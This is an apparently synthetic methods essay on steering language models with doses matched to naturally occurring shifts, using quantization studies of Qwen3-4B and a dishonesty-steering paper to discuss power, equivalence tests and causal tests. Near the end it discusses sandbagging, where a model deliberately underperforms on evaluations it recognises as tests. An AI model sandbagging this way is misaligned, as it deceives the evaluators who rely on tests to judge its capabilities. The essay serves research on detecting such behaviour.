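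## A dose matched to a naturally occurring shift, and how to read a null result

Experimenters usually steer with a dose near the largest that leaves the text coherent, because that gives them the best chance of seeing an effect. Such a dose can push the activations far outside the range that ordinary text produces. Experimenters can instead measure a shift that occurs without steering and use a dose of exactly that size.

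An independent researcher is trying this in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, which began with *Does post-training quantization change welfare-relevant indicators in open-weight language models?* Quantization stores each of a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with fewer bits. This makes the model cheaper to run but changes its behaviour slightly, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, while a 16-bit number can take 65,536. The researcher is investigating whether quantization changes things that some people consider relevant to a model's welfare, such as expressions of distress and attempts to leave a conversation.

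Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that quantization is an unusually clean experiment because the training data, the objective and the prompts all stay the same. But the number of bits is only a nominal dose. In the cases Ferrara examined, the labels on quantized models understated the real compression by a factor of 3 to 14.

### How far four bits move a model

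*Study 2 results* tested Qwen3-4B at 16-, 8-, 4- and 3-bit precision. In each conversation, a user rejected the model's work over six turns with increasing hostility. Each precision had 600 conversations, ten for each of 60 scenarios. Another language model scored how frustrated the replies sounded. The author published the hypotheses beforehand in *Study 2 registration*.

The author also took readings along two directions built from the 16-bit model: one that separates distress from composure, and the assistant axis, which separates the model's default Assistant persona from other characters it could play. The table shows changes from the 16-bit model at the end of the conversation, with Holm-adjusted p-values.

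| Measurement | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Distress reading, model's own replies | −0.083 (p = 0.29) | +0.533 (p = 0.031) |
| Assistant reading, model's own replies | +0.128 (p = 0.017) | −0.798 (p = 0.0002) |
| Frustration score | +0.043 (p = 0.76) | +1.360 (p = 0.0002) |
| Distress reading, fixed text | +0.009 | +0.138 |
| Assistant reading, fixed text | −0.013 | −0.254 |

The post gives no confidence intervals, but we can estimate them from the p-values. If Holm's method doubled the p-value for distress at 4 bits, the shift is about 2.4 standard errors from zero and its 95% interval is roughly 0.1 to 1.0. On the same assumption, the interval for frustration is no wider than about 0.7 to 2.0.

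At 3 bits the share of invalid outputs rose by 63 points, so the equivalent of the coherence limit lies between 3 and 4 bits.

The author reports a dose-response relationship, with distress, the assistant axis and frustration all getting steadily worse as precision falls. The averages for the two readings don't show this. At 8 bits both moved slightly in the opposite direction, the assistant reading significantly so. The evidence for a gradient comes from Page's test, which ranks the three precisions within each scenario and checks whether the ranks follow the dose. If the 4-bit model always ranked highest and the other two came in random order, the test statistic's excess over chance would still average three quarters of its maximum. The data therefore support a change somewhere between 8 and 4 bits, but give little evidence of a gradual change before that.

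The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, in which every version of the model read the same text, written by the 16-bit model. The distress shift at 4 bits was only about a quarter as large, and the assistant shift a third. The rest of each shift evidently developed through the model's own replies. The model reads a slightly more distressed reply back on the next turn, which can push the next reply further in the same direction.

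As a control, the author measured the shift along 32 random directions. On fixed text, the largest random shift was 0.184, so the distress shift of 0.138 was not unusual, but the assistant shift exceeded all 32. On the model's own text, the distress shift was about twice the largest random shift. The author added this check after the planned analysis. He or she concludes that quantization disturbs the activations in many directions, and that the specific movement towards distress arises mainly while the model writes.

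Quantization may also just make the model write worse, and the judge may wrongly score long, repetitive replies as frustrated. After adjusting for length and repetition, the rise in frustration fell from 1.36 to 0.61 and was no longer significant. But this adjustment could also remove a real effect, since frustration itself might make replies longer and more repetitive. In the handful of conversations the author read, the added text was mostly self-criticism, such as "I am a tool. And I have failed you."

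### Adding the shift and taking it away

In the 4-bit model the distress reading and the frustration score rose together, which doesn't show that one caused the other. The author described the next study in a comment under *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, the post that introduced the grader vector. It has two causal tests:

- Sufficiency: steer the 16-bit model along the same directions, by the amount that quantization shifted them, and see whether it becomes as frustrated as the 4-bit model.
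- Necessity: subtract the measured shift from the 4-bit model and see whether its behaviour returns to normal.

The plan also includes holding the readings at a fixed level mid-conversation to see whether this stops the build-up through the model's own replies. Other parts of the plan vary whether the prompt looks like a graded exercise and repeat the sufficiency test on Gemma 3 12B. The finished study is titled *Steering welfare-relevant directions moved the representation, but not [detectably] the behavior*.

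The two tests can give different answers. In the worry experiment, suppose that a user who mentions his father's fatal stroke raises the worry reading by 3 and the rate of advice to see a doctor from 20% to 45%. The researcher adds 3 to the plain message and subtracts 3 from the message about the stroke, with these invented results:

| Message | Worry reading at the plain level | Worry reading 3 higher |
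|---|---|---|
| Headache only | 20% | 28% |
| Headache and father's stroke | 24% | 45% |

Adding the worry produces only 8 of the 25 points, but removing it eliminates 21. The stroke alone adds 4 points, and the remaining 13 appear only when both are present. Perhaps the worry makes the model more cautious, but the model needs a medical reason before it sends someone to a doctor. With only the sufficiency test, she would have concluded that worry hardly matters, and with only the necessity test, that it is nearly the whole explanation.

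A failed necessity test can mislead as well. If two representations can each produce the advice, removing either one changes nothing.

For quantization, it isn't obvious which shift to match. The distress reading rose by 0.138 on fixed text and by 0.533 on text the model wrote itself. If the experimenter adds 0.533 from the start and the model's replies amplify it by the same factor, the reading will rise by about 2.1, four times the shift she meant to reproduce. If she adds 0.138, the replies may amplify it to 0.533. Either way, she should check that the reading at the end of the conversation matches the 4-bit model's.

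The distress component is also a small part of what quantization does. In a space of d dimensions, a vector's average projection on a random direction, ignoring signs, is about 0.8/√d of its length. Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers in its residual stream, and the average random projection on fixed text was 0.073. The whole shift therefore has a length of about

0.073 × √2560 ÷ 0.8 = 4.6

If the distress direction has length one, like the random directions, the distress component of 0.138 is 3% of the length of the average shift. On the model's own text, it is about 9%. If an experimenter adds only this component and the behaviour doesn't appear, something in the rest of the shift could still be the cause. She could test this by adding the entire average shift, then the distress component alone, then the remainder alone.

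### Why a large dose does not answer the question

Suppose a dose of 30 raises the rate of a behaviour from 20% to 83%. This shows that the direction can affect the behaviour, but not that a naturally occurring shift of 3 makes a noticeable difference.

If the log odds rise in proportion to the dose, the dose of 30 adds 3.0 to them and the matched dose adds 0.3, which raises the rate from 20% to only 25%. A handful of runs is enough to detect the large effect, but 100 runs per dose would detect the small one only about 13% of the time. A single proportional relationship would therefore produce a strong effect at the large dose and no visible effect at the matched dose.

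The dose-response curve may also be irregular. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one steering vector to steer a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. The vector was trained to do this, so ordinary vectors may rarely behave this way. But it shows that a large dose can have a different kind of effect from a small one, so experimenters who want to know the effect of a small shift need to test it directly.

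An experimenter who matches the dose to a naturally occurring shift cannot raise it when the effect is too small to see, so she can only collect more data.

### Seven dishonesty curves

Very large doses can also produce a result that looks like a null. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. The difference between their average activations gave a "dishonesty" direction, which Zolfaghari added to the honest version. The doses were multiples of the average activation norm. Each condition had 60 questions. One model appears three times because it was trained with three random seeds.

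| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Highest minus lowest (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 78% | 53% | 80% | 80% | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 62% | 18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 50% | 45% | 55% | 60% | 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B, seed 42 | 53% | 43% | 48% | 45% | 57% | 13 |
| Gemma 2 2B, seed 123 | 55% | 43% | 47% | 50% | 60% | 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, seed 456 | 70% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 72% | 25 |
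| Pythia 1.4B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 48% | 55% | 7 |

The percentages are rates of incorrect answers. The paper gives a "range" of 1.7 to 25 points for the seven runs, but this is the rate at +2 minus the rate at −2. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 7 to 27 points, depending on the run.

Zolfaghari draws no causal conclusion because the effects are small compared with the noise, don't rise steadily with the dose, and come with broken text. The broken text is the decisive reason. Even a dose of 1 adds a vector as long as the activation itself, and most runs added it within the first three layers. The sample replies at doses of 1 and 2 often repeated a single word or short string dozens of times.

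A program scored each reply by whether it was closer in meaning to a correct or an incorrect reference answer. Even nonsense will be closer to one of them, so it might count as incorrect about half the time. The unsteered models scored between 43% and 53%, so a dose that turned the replies into nonsense could leave the rate almost unchanged. The flat curve would then make it look as if the direction had no effect. The experiment included no dose between 0 and 1, where the replies might have stayed coherent. Zolfaghari suggests testing smaller steps.

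The first reason holds for most runs but not all. A chi-squared test of whether the five rates differ gives p ≈ 0.0002 for Llama and p = 0.005 for the third Gemma seed, and both results remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for seven runs. But Llama's rate is about as high at −1 as at +1, and the Gemma seed's is about as high at −2 as at +2, which looks like the effect of disturbing the model rather than making it dishonest.

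The direction might not represent dishonesty. A probe separated the honest and dishonest versions almost perfectly on the original questions (AUROC of at least 0.9997) but barely better than chance when the questions were reworded (0.52 to 0.59), so the direction depends heavily on the wording.

### The largest gap among several doses

Summarising a curve by the gap between its highest and lowest rates can mislead, because that gap can't be negative and so is above zero even when the dose does nothing.

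With 60 runs and a true rate of 50% at every dose, each observed rate has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 60) = 6.5 points

The expected gap between the highest and lowest of several independent rates is a known multiple of that standard error:

| Number of doses | Multiple of the standard error | Expected gap with 60 runs per dose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 7 points |
| 3 | 1.69 | 11 points |
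| 5 | 2.33 | 15 points |
| 8 | 2.85 | 18 points |

The seven gaps in the dishonesty experiment average 17 points, barely more than the 15 that chance would produce if none of the five doses had any effect. If every dose used the same questions, chance would usually produce smaller gaps, because an easy question tends to be easy at every dose.

Adding doses to a curve makes the problem worse, so the researcher should choose one comparison beforehand, such as the matched dose against the baseline, or use a trend test.

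### What sixty runs can detect

A test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. A test has 80% power at the usual 5% significance level when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. A result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and 80% of results pass that threshold when the true difference is 0.84 standard errors beyond it.

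For two independent rates near 50%, with n runs each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5/n). The smallest difference that the experiment can reliably detect is therefore

2.8 × √(0.5 ÷ 60) = 0.256

or about 26 points. A direction that raised the rate of wrong answers from 45% to 55% would matter a great deal in practice, but an experiment with 60 runs per dose would miss it about four times out of five.

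Significant results from a weak experiment are also misleading. In the earlier example, a matched dose raised the rate from 20% to 25%, but with 100 runs per dose, a difference has to reach nearly 12 points to be significant. Any significant increase would therefore be more than twice the true effect.

*Study 2 results* describes the distress shift at 4 bits as 2.7 times the smallest shift the study could detect. By the same rule, at 80% power, that shift would be about 7.6 standard errors from zero, and the p-value would be far below the reported 0.031, which corresponds to about 2.4 standard errors. The readings at 4 bits evidently varied far more than the author had planned for, so the study was much less sensitive there than the post suggests.

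### Showing that an effect is small

To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test, because a p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that the effect is absent. She chooses a margin in advance, the smallest difference that would matter, and then tests two claims: that the true difference is at or above the margin, and that it is at or below minus the margin. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she concludes that the true difference is smaller than the margin in either direction. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST.

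Running two one-sided tests for equivalence, each at the 5% level, gives the same result as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% outside it at one end.

With a margin of 5 points and rates near 50%, the interval fits only if

1.645 × √(0.5/n) ≤ 0.05

which requires at least about 540 runs per arm. Even then it fits only if the two observed rates are exactly equal. To have an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, she needs about 1,700.

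| Difference or margin | Runs per arm to detect it with 80% power | Fewest runs that could show equivalence | Runs for an 80% chance of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 100 | 34 | 110 |
| 10 points | 390 | 140 | 430 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 540 | 1,710 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 3,400 | 10,700 |

The last column is for a true difference of zero. With a margin of 5 points and a true difference of 2, she needs about 3,400 runs per arm. An experiment with 60 runs per arm and identical rates has a 90% interval of −15 to 15 points, so it can rule out only very large effects. These figures are for independent runs, and clustering raises them.

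The frustration scores at 8 bits are a real example. The author set the margin at the smallest effect the study could detect, which works out at about 0.34. The estimate was 0.043, and the equivalence test's p-value of 0.014 implies a standard error of about 0.135. The 90% interval is therefore about −0.18 to 0.27, inside the margins. This supports the claim that 8-bit quantization hardly changes expressed frustration in this model. Some of the study's other null results didn't pass the equivalence test, and the author says these are only absence of evidence.

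But the smallest detectable effect is a questionable choice of margin. It is about 2.8 standard errors in any well-planned study, so a study with no true effect will pass at that margin about 75% of the time, whether it has 60 runs or 60,000. A smaller study gets a wider margin. The margin should be based on the size of effect that matters, and a matched design gives a natural way to choose it. Quantizing to 4 bits raised frustration by 1.36. If steering by the matched amount changed frustration by less than 0.34 in either direction, the shift along those directions would explain less than a quarter of the rise.

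The same reasoning applies to tests of sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. *Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage*, the informal test of evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B, reports a negative result. Readers can judge such a result only if they know how much sandbagging there was to remove. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly in deployment and 50% in an evaluation. Suppressing its awareness of the test should then restore at most about 10 points. With 60 questions per arm, an experiment would fail to detect that recovery about 80% of the time, even if steering had removed the sandbagging completely.

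The researcher with the worry vector would face this problem at her matched dose of 3. If 28 of 100 replies recommended a doctor, compared with 20 of 100 at baseline, the difference would be 8 points, with a 95% interval of −4 to 20. She could correctly report no significant effect, but the father's stroke raised the rate by 25 points, and her interval would be consistent with worry alone producing anything from none to four fifths of that increase.
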